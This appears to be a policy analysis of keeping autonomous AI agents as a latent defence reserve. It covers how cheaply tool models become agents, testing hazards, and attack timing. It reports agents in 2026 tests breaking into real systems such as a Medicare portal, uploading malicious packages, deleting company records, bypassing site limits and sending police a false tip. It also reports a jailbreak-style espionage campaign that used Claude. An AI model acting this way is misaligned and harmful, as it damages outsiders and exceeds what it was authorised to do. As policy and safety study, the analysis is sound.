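This wording fits a hedging strategy, and it identifies the event that would end the restraint. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing the weapons or already has them, so the wording does not show how ready the country is to field them.

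The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives a better idea of which options it wants to keep. Its spokesman said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said case-by-case exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable argument for holding an option. The dispute also shows that a supplier's terms of use can be one of the obstacles to turning a tool model into a weapon.

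The United States is probably at several degrees of readiness at once. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has gone much further with narrower systems. Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that in October it was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command with a component in each service. A Senate committee's draft law would require autonomous weapons to have a means of termination and a fail-safe for manual control, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

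Britain took a third position in 2017. In correspondence quoted by UNA-UK, the Foreign Office wrote that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", but that existing law was sufficient. A government can easily change such an intention.

International law is unlikely to hold any of these states to a particular degree of readiness soon. In November 2026 a UN conference failed to authorise treaty negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" and the words "prohibitions and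 restrictions" disappeared in the early hours of the last day. Experts now have two years to draft a text whose legal force is undecided.

That same week, the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On a loose reading, even a fielded autonomous mode would comply with that agreement, because a sailor who switches a gun to automatic is a human involved in a decision.

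### Where latency ends

A tool model and a shelved scaffold both fit the definition of latency. The ingredients for training a model fit only if the holder could quickly train one that is good enough. Otherwise they are industrial potential, which most rich countries have to some degree.

A stored agent is harder to classify. Its owner may be hedging, but the agent already exists, so it is closer to a stockpile than to latency. Running an internal agent with access to working systems is deployment on a small scale. Fielding a system with its autonomous mode off is also small-scale deployment, because the owner has already put the agent where it will act and withheld only the order to start.

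The shelved scaffold is therefore the most advanced condition that still counts as latency, though the term does not quite fit. To test the scaffold, the engineers had to connect it to the model and let it act, so they were running an autonomous agent during the test.

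## How short the path is from a tool model to an autonomous agent

The argument for a reserve starts from the premise that a country or company can be able to deploy agents without having built any. Engineering work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Bengio's view that turning a tool model into an agent is simple. Someone who already has a capable model can make a working agent from it in a few days for a few thousand dollars. There is much less evidence that such an agent would be good enough to use for defense.

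### The loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", makes it act by repeating four steps:

1. Observe. The scaffold gives the model a text containing the goal, the available tools and the history so far.
2. Choose. The model writes its next action, such as a command to list everyone logged in to a server.
3. Act. The scaffold runs the command.
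4. Record. The scaffold adds the result to the history and starts again, unless the model has declared the task finished or used up its allowance of steps.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the choice as

a(t) ~ π( · | c(s(t)))

where s(t) is everything the system has stored at step t, c(s(t)) is the part of it that the scaffold shows the model, π is the model, and a(t) is the action drawn from the model's probabilities. The model remembers nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold shows it. The memory and the stored goal are therefore ordinary software, which a programmer can write without changing the model at all.

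The software that turns a model into an agent can be very short. The developers of mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming tasks, say its core is about a hundred lines. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus models solved 76.8 percent of a set of programming tasks with it, compared with 77.6 percent with a full-featured framework. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, began in late 2025 as the side project of one programmer, Peter Steinberger.

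Researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, it often matters more than the choice between leading models. In their main example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of a benchmark's tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own. The scores of six leading models using the standard scaffold differed by at most 4.9 points. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) found a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.8 percent with OpenAI's scaffold and 92.3 percent with Anthropic's. On the same tests, changing the scaffold changed the score of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 by less than one point.

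*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In runs of three models on 642 tasks, the scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the task itself 32 percent. These results conflict less than they seem to, because individual runs vary a great deal by chance. If about half the runs succeeded, 0.3 percent of the variance would mean that the scaffolds' average scores had a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points. The scaffold had a larger effect on the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) used. One model used 1.3 million per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

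A plain loop is enough to get a strong model working, though a scaffold matched to the model may work noticeably better. A scaffold written now and kept for later may therefore be a poor match for the models available then. Zhang and colleagues cite a design that separates the scaffold from the model because the assumptions in scaffolds become outdated faster than models improve.

### Training on examples

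A loop is useless if the model can't operate the tools. A model that writes its commands in the wrong format will fail as an agent, even if it is capable in other ways. The holder of a true tool model would therefore have to train it to use tools.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a cheap way to train a model to act as a coding agent. The researchers started with Qwen 3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and used a stronger model as its teacher. They pointed the teacher to a random function in a codebase and told it, vaguely, that there was a bug nearby. The teacher changed the code and described the change. Then it started again with only the description and tried to reproduce the change. Each attempt left a record of reasoning, commands and results, and the researchers trained Qwen 3-32B to imitate thousands of these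 records.

They expected to need a quality check, so they measured how many lines of the original change the second attempt reproduced. But unchecked records worked just as well. Even a failed attempt seems to teach a model how to navigate code and turn an instruction into an edit.

The researchers tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. It solved 49.5 percent of them, up from 24.4 percent before training. Generating the data and training the model cost about $2,000 and took 40 GPU-days, or little more than a day on the team's 32 GPUs. Dettmers (2026), one of the five team members, compared these resources to "a hot plate and a frying pan". Ai2 (2026) said that a single researcher did most of the building.

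Cheap improvements of this kind already existed in 2023, when Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, including scaffolds and tool use. Most improved performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

But Ai2's method depends on a teacher that is already an agent, and Shen and colleagues note that students rarely do much better than their teachers. A holder that had never built an agent would have to use someone else's as the teacher. That is easy today because several capable agents are open-weight, but it would be much harder if every developer had held back.

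### Reinforcement learning

To make a model better than the best available teacher, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. This takes more people and more equipment, including sealed environments where the model can make thousands of attempts. Shen and colleagues found that recent papers on such training for programming agents averaged twelve or more authors, and they matched one of those agents at a twenty-sixth of the cost by using examples instead. Reinforcement learning also works badly if the model starts out too weak, because it then has few successes to learn from.

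The best-known published figure comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its existing base model into the reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000. The training took less than two weeks on 512 chips. The base model had cost about $6 million. R1 learned mainly to solve problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and did not practise long tasks with tools. Training an agent is likely to cost more, since one attempt at a long task can take hours.

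Reinforcement learning can also adapt a model to an unfamiliar scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 22.6 points in OpenAI's scaffold, but by only 0.6 points in the scaffold made by the model's own developers.

The harder problem for a defender is deciding what to reward. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. A program can check whether an agent found a planted intruder, but it is much harder to check whether the agent kept a power company safe for a month without locking out its engineers. A holder could train the agent on simulated networks, but it might learn habits that work only there.

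### Running, testing and connecting

Running agents can cost far more than making them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That is more than eleven times what Ai2 spent on data and training for its agent.

The table assumes the holder already has a capable model. The times for writing a scaffold and for testing and connection are rough estimates.

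| Step | Time | Cost | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a scaffold | Hours to days | Little beyond wages | One programmer |
| Training on examples | Days | About $2,000 for Ai2's agent | Five or fewer |
| Reinforcement learning | Two weeks of computing for R1, plus preparation | $294,000 for R1, probably more for long tasks | Often a dozen specialists |
| Running the agents | At once, if chips are free | Up to $23,000 a day for one heavy user | Data-centre staff |
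| Testing and connection | Weeks to months | Depends on the network | Security engineers and the network's operator |

The steps up to and including reinforcement learning are general, so a holder can do them once or copy them from someone else. Testing and connection differ for every network. An agent that has learned to defend a bank's computers may not know that restarting a certain machine in a power station would cut power to a town.

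### How long a task agents can complete

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of how far agents have come. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long experts take over each task. They then run the agents and fit a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

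P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Because the models are public, an outsider could get roughly the same results by putting one in a good scaffold.

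The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. An older version of the test had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). As models began to solve most of them, the results depended increasingly on how analysts handled the data. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

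The 50 percent success standard is a bigger limitation for defence. If β were 1, to take an illustrative value, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure may be unreliable, because the curve is a poor guide to very short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.

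### From a demonstration to a dependable system

Agents do worse on real work at companies than these figures suggest. Udinmwen reported that, by OpenAI's count, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

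*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at 80 percent success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes. Critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Both objections could narrow the gap, but it is so large that they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

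In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

None of this work involved an opponent. An agent defending a network would face people and machines trying to deceive it, and its mistakes could do as much damage as the attack. One programmer can demonstrate an agent that removes an intruder from a test network. But an electricity company would need to know how often the agent misses an intruder and how often it shuts down something vital before depending on it, and nobody can measure either rate from a single success.

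### Scientist AI

If ordinary language models are so easy to turn into agents, one response is to build a different kind of model, and Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is the most developed proposal. Ordinary models learn by imitating people, who have goals of their own, and reinforcement learning then rewards the models for reaching goals. Bengio and colleagues think either stage can produce an agent that deceives people or protects itself.

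Bengio and colleagues propose a system that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers would set the training objective independently of the real-world effects of the system's answers, and the objective would have a single best solution. More computing power should therefore bring the system closer to the right probabilities. By contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as they grow. Users could prevent self-fulfilling predictions by asking about an imagined world in which the system does not exist.

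These precautions are meant to stop agency from emerging unintentionally. They would not stop a person from adding it. When the system works as a guardrail, it estimates

P(harm | action, situation)

and blocks the action if the probability is too high. Someone could replace "harm" with a goal, ask the same question about a thousand possible actions, and carry out the one with the highest

P(goal | action, situation)

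Repeating this after each result would turn a tool model into an agent. Bengio accepts that this is possible. He and his colleagues also expect that society may build powerful agents anyway, and they offer Scientist AI as a safer way to help research superintelligent systems.

A converted Scientist AI might make a better reserve than an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because its operators could inspect the probabilities behind each action and check it for harm. But if the planner and the guardrail used the same world model, they would share its errors. If the model wrongly judged a command to be harmless, the planner might choose that command and the guardrail would let it through.

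Bengio and colleagues list other ways to limit an agent, such as giving it knowledge of only one field, restricting what it can do, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. A network defender could work under the first two limits. Short-range planning would handicap it more if attackers planned their campaigns over weeks.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The idea of building AI only as a tool predates language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like an online map, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His economic argument was that a person who has to approve every step slows the system down, so owners who remove that person will get more done. He also argued that a system that chooses its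 own data and experiments can learn faster, so agents should eventually be better even at answering questions.

Commercial AI has largely gone the way he expected. OpenAI became famous for a chatbot, but by September 2026 it had what it called an automated research intern, which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decided which systems to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

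Agents don't always perform better, however. *Mingbird* (2026) cites Agentless, a deliberately narrow scaffold that did better than freely acting agents at some software tasks. The pressure to convert a tool into an agent is strongest where waiting for a person is the main cause of delay, as in network defence against fast attackers.

### Thin abstention or a slow reserve

If a tool model can quickly be turned into an autonomous agent, it is a more credible reserve, but a promise not to deploy agents means less. A country with a strong tool model could make that promise, but it would barely limit what the country could do a week later. Anyone who downloaded or stole the model would be just as close to having an agent. If the conversion took longer, the promise would mean more and the model would be less useful to a thief, but the country would also need more time to build an agent in an emergency.

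The evidence suggests that the path from a tool model to an agent that sometimes works is short, but the path to one that a defender can depend on is much longer. That favours attackers, who can often tolerate failure. If defending agents stop 80 percent of attempts to break into a network, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has an 89 percent chance of getting in at least once. An attacker might therefore be satisfied with a cheap conversion that would be useless to a defender as a reserve.

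The slow part of the path helps the defender because other people can't easily copy it. A rival that steals a model does not also get a power company's permission to use it, or engineers who know which machines an agent must never touch. The defender could prepare much of this using only tool models. Its engineers could map the network, write the limits on an agent's actions, and record how human experts respond to practice attacks, for later use as training examples. The final tests would still require a running agent.

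## Whether the danger begins at training or at deployment

Testing an agent requires running it, and in 2026 agents did real damage during tests. This matters for the second premise of the argument for a reserve, that holding autonomous AI back removes much of the danger. The premise is weak if most of the danger appears as soon as a developer has trained the model, and much stronger if it appears only when the agent can act on working systems.

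### Five hazards

The danger consists of at least five hazards, which begin at different degrees of readiness.

| Hazard | Degree at which it begins | Effect of storing the system unused |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of the weights | Tool model | A thief can still copy them, though the holder can keep them offline |
| Harmful action during training or testing | Shelved scaffold, when engineers first try it out, or the training of a stored agent | Stops until the next test |
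| Misuse by the holder | Tool model | Fewer people have daily access, but whoever controls the store can take the system out |
| Loss of control | Shelved scaffold, in the same trials, growing with internal use | Stops while no copy is running |
| Spread of know-how | Ingredients | Outsiders can't learn from the model's answers, but staff still change jobs |

An agent that deletes a stranger's files during a test has done harm, but its developer can still end the run. Loss of control means that the developer can no longer stop the agent, perhaps because copies of it are running on other people's computers.

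Misuse gets worse as the system becomes more autonomous. The owner of a private tool model can already ask it for help with hacking. With agents, a handful of people could do work that used to need a large staff, some of whom might have refused to take part.

Storing a model instead of deploying it protects less against theft than against other dangers, and the cumulative risk of theft grows each year the model is kept. If thieves had a 3 percent chance of success each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent. A theft in the early years would matter most, because by the tenth year the model would be ten years out of date.

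### The case for training

Most companies' safety policies have focused on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but that a powerful model can harm people who never use it. Thieves might steal it, employees might secretly misuse it, or it might pursue unintended goals while still in training. METR points out that governments require strict security from laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone uses the results.

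METR's best argument is that some of a model's risks can't be reversed once it has been trained. A company can withdraw a public model to stop outsiders from misusing it, and can stop its own staff from using it too. But stopping training doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. METR therefore wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to avoid training models that their safeguards can't handle. For a hedger, that would favour keeping only the ingredients or a weaker tool model.

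This argument depends on how well the holder guards the weights. METR claims that possession is dangerous "absent strong security". A government could store a single encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection, whereas a company whose staff use the model every day has to keep the weights on many working servers.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, said in April 2025 that it expected the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. A company can use such a system to automate the work of its researchers, who are its scarcest resource, and so build better systems faster without competitors or regulators knowing. Apollo identified two main risks. A system with the wrong goals could influence the research that produces its successors, and a company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

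Both risks Apollo describes come from internal deployment, since a model that nobody runs can't influence its successors. Apollo's argument therefore doesn't show that the danger begins at training.

### The case for deployment

METR accepts that testing before release would be a sensible focus if most of the risk came from malicious users or from mass adoption. The reasoning behind that view can be reconstructed as a multiplication:

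Expected harm = number of runs × P(harmful act in a run) × damage per harmful act

Storing an agent doesn't change how likely it is to misbehave in any one run, but it greatly reduces the number of runs and the damage each harmful act can do. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000. A thousand trials in a sealed laboratory would have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one harmful act, which would damage only the laboratory's own machines. A million runs on the networks of banks and hospitals would produce about a hundred harmful acts, which would harm outsiders.

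The reasoning fails if the agent is stolen, because the thief then decides how many copies to run and what they can access. It also assumes that a developer runs an agent much less before release than after. That may be true of a government with one stored agent, but it isn't true of the leading companies. When OpenAI looked for past misbehaviour by its agents in 2026, it had to search billions of evaluation and training runs. A developer working at that scale could expect to see rare failures before release.

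### What agents did in 2026

One of those failures affected Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

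OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, and took another four weeks to email the agency that runs Medicare. The agency didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

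Anthropic's worst cases came from security exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving four different models. Each model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, which is normal in such tests.

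Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

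Anthropic missed the January incident when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

At first, Anthropic attributed the attacks mostly to operational mistakes, since the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' tendencies to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to keep pursuing the task even when it could cause harm, were also to blame. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to escape supervision and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, so these were harmful actions during testing and not loss of control.

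The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5. It deliberately gave the model internet access, its standard practice at the time. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer tests hacking skills that way.

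Other cases were much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world effects minimal.

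In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

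These incidents show that an agent can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. They are weaker evidence that the danger begins at training, because each required a connection to real systems. Anthropic believes that its four security incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Permission also mattered, since Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

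Safeguards can also make a released model less dangerous per run than the same model in testing. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A holder that stores an agent for network defence may not be able to rely on such safeguards, because a defender's job includes looking for ways to break into a system.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

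In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

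OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were already releasing some models to selected partners first, delaying others and pausing some training, though neither was stopping.

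A company that withholds its best model from customers but uses it internally every day appears to hold a reserve. Withholding the model reduces misuse by outsiders and keeps rivals from learning from its answers. But the company still faces the risks of theft, misuse by its own staff and loss of control, and the second premise is mostly false for it. The premise is much more plausible for a holder that stores the model without running it, though that holder gives up the faster research that makes internal use attractive.

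### Rules for unreleased models

Lawmakers have started to treat unreleased models as a source of danger. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of internal use. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments.

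The law's duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report stolen weights and loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured, although they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. A breach like the one at Medicare would probably not qualify. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it might not cover a very capable model trained with less computing power.

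The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assess severe risks and protect their models throughout development and after release, but they must give regulators a full report on a model only when they put it on the market. The AI Act, the law behind the code, also applies mainly to models on the market, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore keep a stored agent without having to follow the Act or the code.

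### The untested reserve

A stored agent is safest while nobody runs it, but its owner learns nothing about it in that time. The owner would therefore understand the agent least on the day it was activated, probably in the middle of an attack, with little time to correct mistakes. Testing the agent beforehand would teach the owner more, but each realistic test brings back some of the hazards that storage removed.

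The best reply is to test in stages and in isolation. The holder of an agent for an electricity grid could first show it records of past attacks and compare its proposed actions with what experts did. The agent could then act on a replica of the grid's network with no outside connection. After that, it could watch the live network without permission to change anything, and finally control a small part of it for a limited time. The holder could stop after any stage that went badly.

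Better monitoring makes this more practical than it was at the start of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Anthropic, describes a classifier that watches tests as they happen. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent evaluations run in its own isolation software. It found that models had exploited some configuration mistakes, but found no case in which a model had broken through to outside systems or compromised them.

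Isolation still depends on people setting it up correctly, and the failures of 2026 show how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Isolation also makes the tests less realistic, because an agent on a sealed replica doesn't face a real attacker or an engineer who changes a setting without telling anyone.

Rare failures are hard to find in any test. If an agent acts harmfully in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful act in n runs is

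(1 − p)^n

A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a harmful act to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one in any given run is below one in 10,000. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of work. At ten hours a run, a thousand agents working in parallel would need over twelve days, and the holder would have to repeat the test after any important change to the agent.

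Even 30,000 clean runs would be weak evidence of safety if the agent behaved differently in tests than in deployment. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models misbehaved in about 30 percent of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might therefore be more careful on a real network, or they might mistake a real network for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Anthropic describes building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem. Its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

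The later stages of testing would answer some of these questions, but an agent that controls even a small part of a live grid is already deployed on a small scale. A holder that stops testing at the sealed replica keeps its reserve undeployed, but won't learn how the agent behaves on the real grid until there is an emergency.

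## Whether a reserve can be activated before an attack does its damage

A grid operator that keeps its agent in storage assumes it will have time to test, connect and authorise the agent once an attack begins. That depends on the speed of the attack and on delays that have little to do with engineering.

### The timing condition

A reserve can stop an attack only if

T(notice) + T(decide) + T(activate) + T(effect) < T(damage)

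Timing starts at the first detectable sign of the attack. T(notice) is the time the defender takes to spot that sign and recognise what it means. T(decide) is the time officials take to give permission. T(activate) is the time taken by the other steps of activation, such as testing and connection. T(effect) is the time the running agents need to prevent the harm. T(damage) is the time from the first detectable sign to irreversible damage, which is the warning time plus the length of the attack.

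Suppose a defender needs two days to notice an attack, one to decide, three to activate the reserve and four for the agents to take effect, or ten days in all. The table compares this hypothetical response time with a six-hour intrusion and a three-month campaign, and adds two variations.

| Case | Notice | Decide | Activate | Take effect | Total | Time available | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
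| Six-hour intrusion | 2 days | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days | 10 days | 6 hours | No |
| Three-month campaign | 2 days | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days | 10 days | 90 days | Yes |
| The same campaign, noticed late | 83 days | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days | 91 days | 90 days | No |
| Six-hour intrusion, agent already installed | 1 hour | None, authorised in advance | 1 minute | 3 hours | About 4 hours | 6 hours | Yes |

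Activating the reserve takes ten days, forty times as long as the six-hour intrusion. The longest delay is waiting for it to take effect, but shortening that alone would not help, because the decision takes a day, which is already four times as long as the intrusion. The three-month campaign leaves the defender eighty days to spare, and the defender is likely to run out of time only by failing to notice the attack.

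Starting activation while officials were still deciding would only cut the ten days to nine. To stop the six-hour intrusion in time, the defender would need a small-scale deployment, with an agent already on the network, its autonomous mode off, and a decision made beforehand about when to switch that mode on.

### How fast intruders move

Criminals are often much faster than six hours. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) found that in 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to others on the network. The fastest case took 27 seconds. (CrowdStrike calls this interval "breakout time", which is unrelated to the nuclear term.) In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes.

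Criminal groups also cooperate faster than they used to. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

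Spies take longer and are harder to notice. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being found, was 14 days across all its cases in 2025 and 122 days for espionage. A three-month espionage campaign would therefore typically be over before the victim knew about it. Dwell time overstates T(notice) a little, since an intruder may leave no detectable sign at first. But some intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and victims that had done so could no longer find out how the intruders had got in.

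Defenders also face a deadline when new software flaws become public. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, where code showing how to exploit a flaw had been published, 88 percent of the exploitation it saw in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the code's release. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, reports a median of 80 days between a flaw's official publication and the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Both figures can be right, because the two firms measure from different events and count different things.

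Garrity also found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Kutscher attributes most successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures, not to AI. People with good tools therefore carried out most of the fast attacks in these figures, and their speed is only a minimum for what capable agents might achieve.

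### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

The Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 gives some idea of how agents change the timing. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. The operators chose the targets, and Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them.

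In one example, Claude took one to four hours to get from a first scan to a foothold inside the network, and its human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours using stolen credentials to enter a database, copying it and sorting the contents by their value to a spy, and human review took five to twenty minutes. The two stages add up to three to ten hours of Claude's work and at most half an hour of a person's, not counting the time Claude spent moving between systems.

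Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its full extent. It banned accounts as it found them, which restricted the attackers before the investigation ended. Still, an agent could steal a database in far less than ten days.

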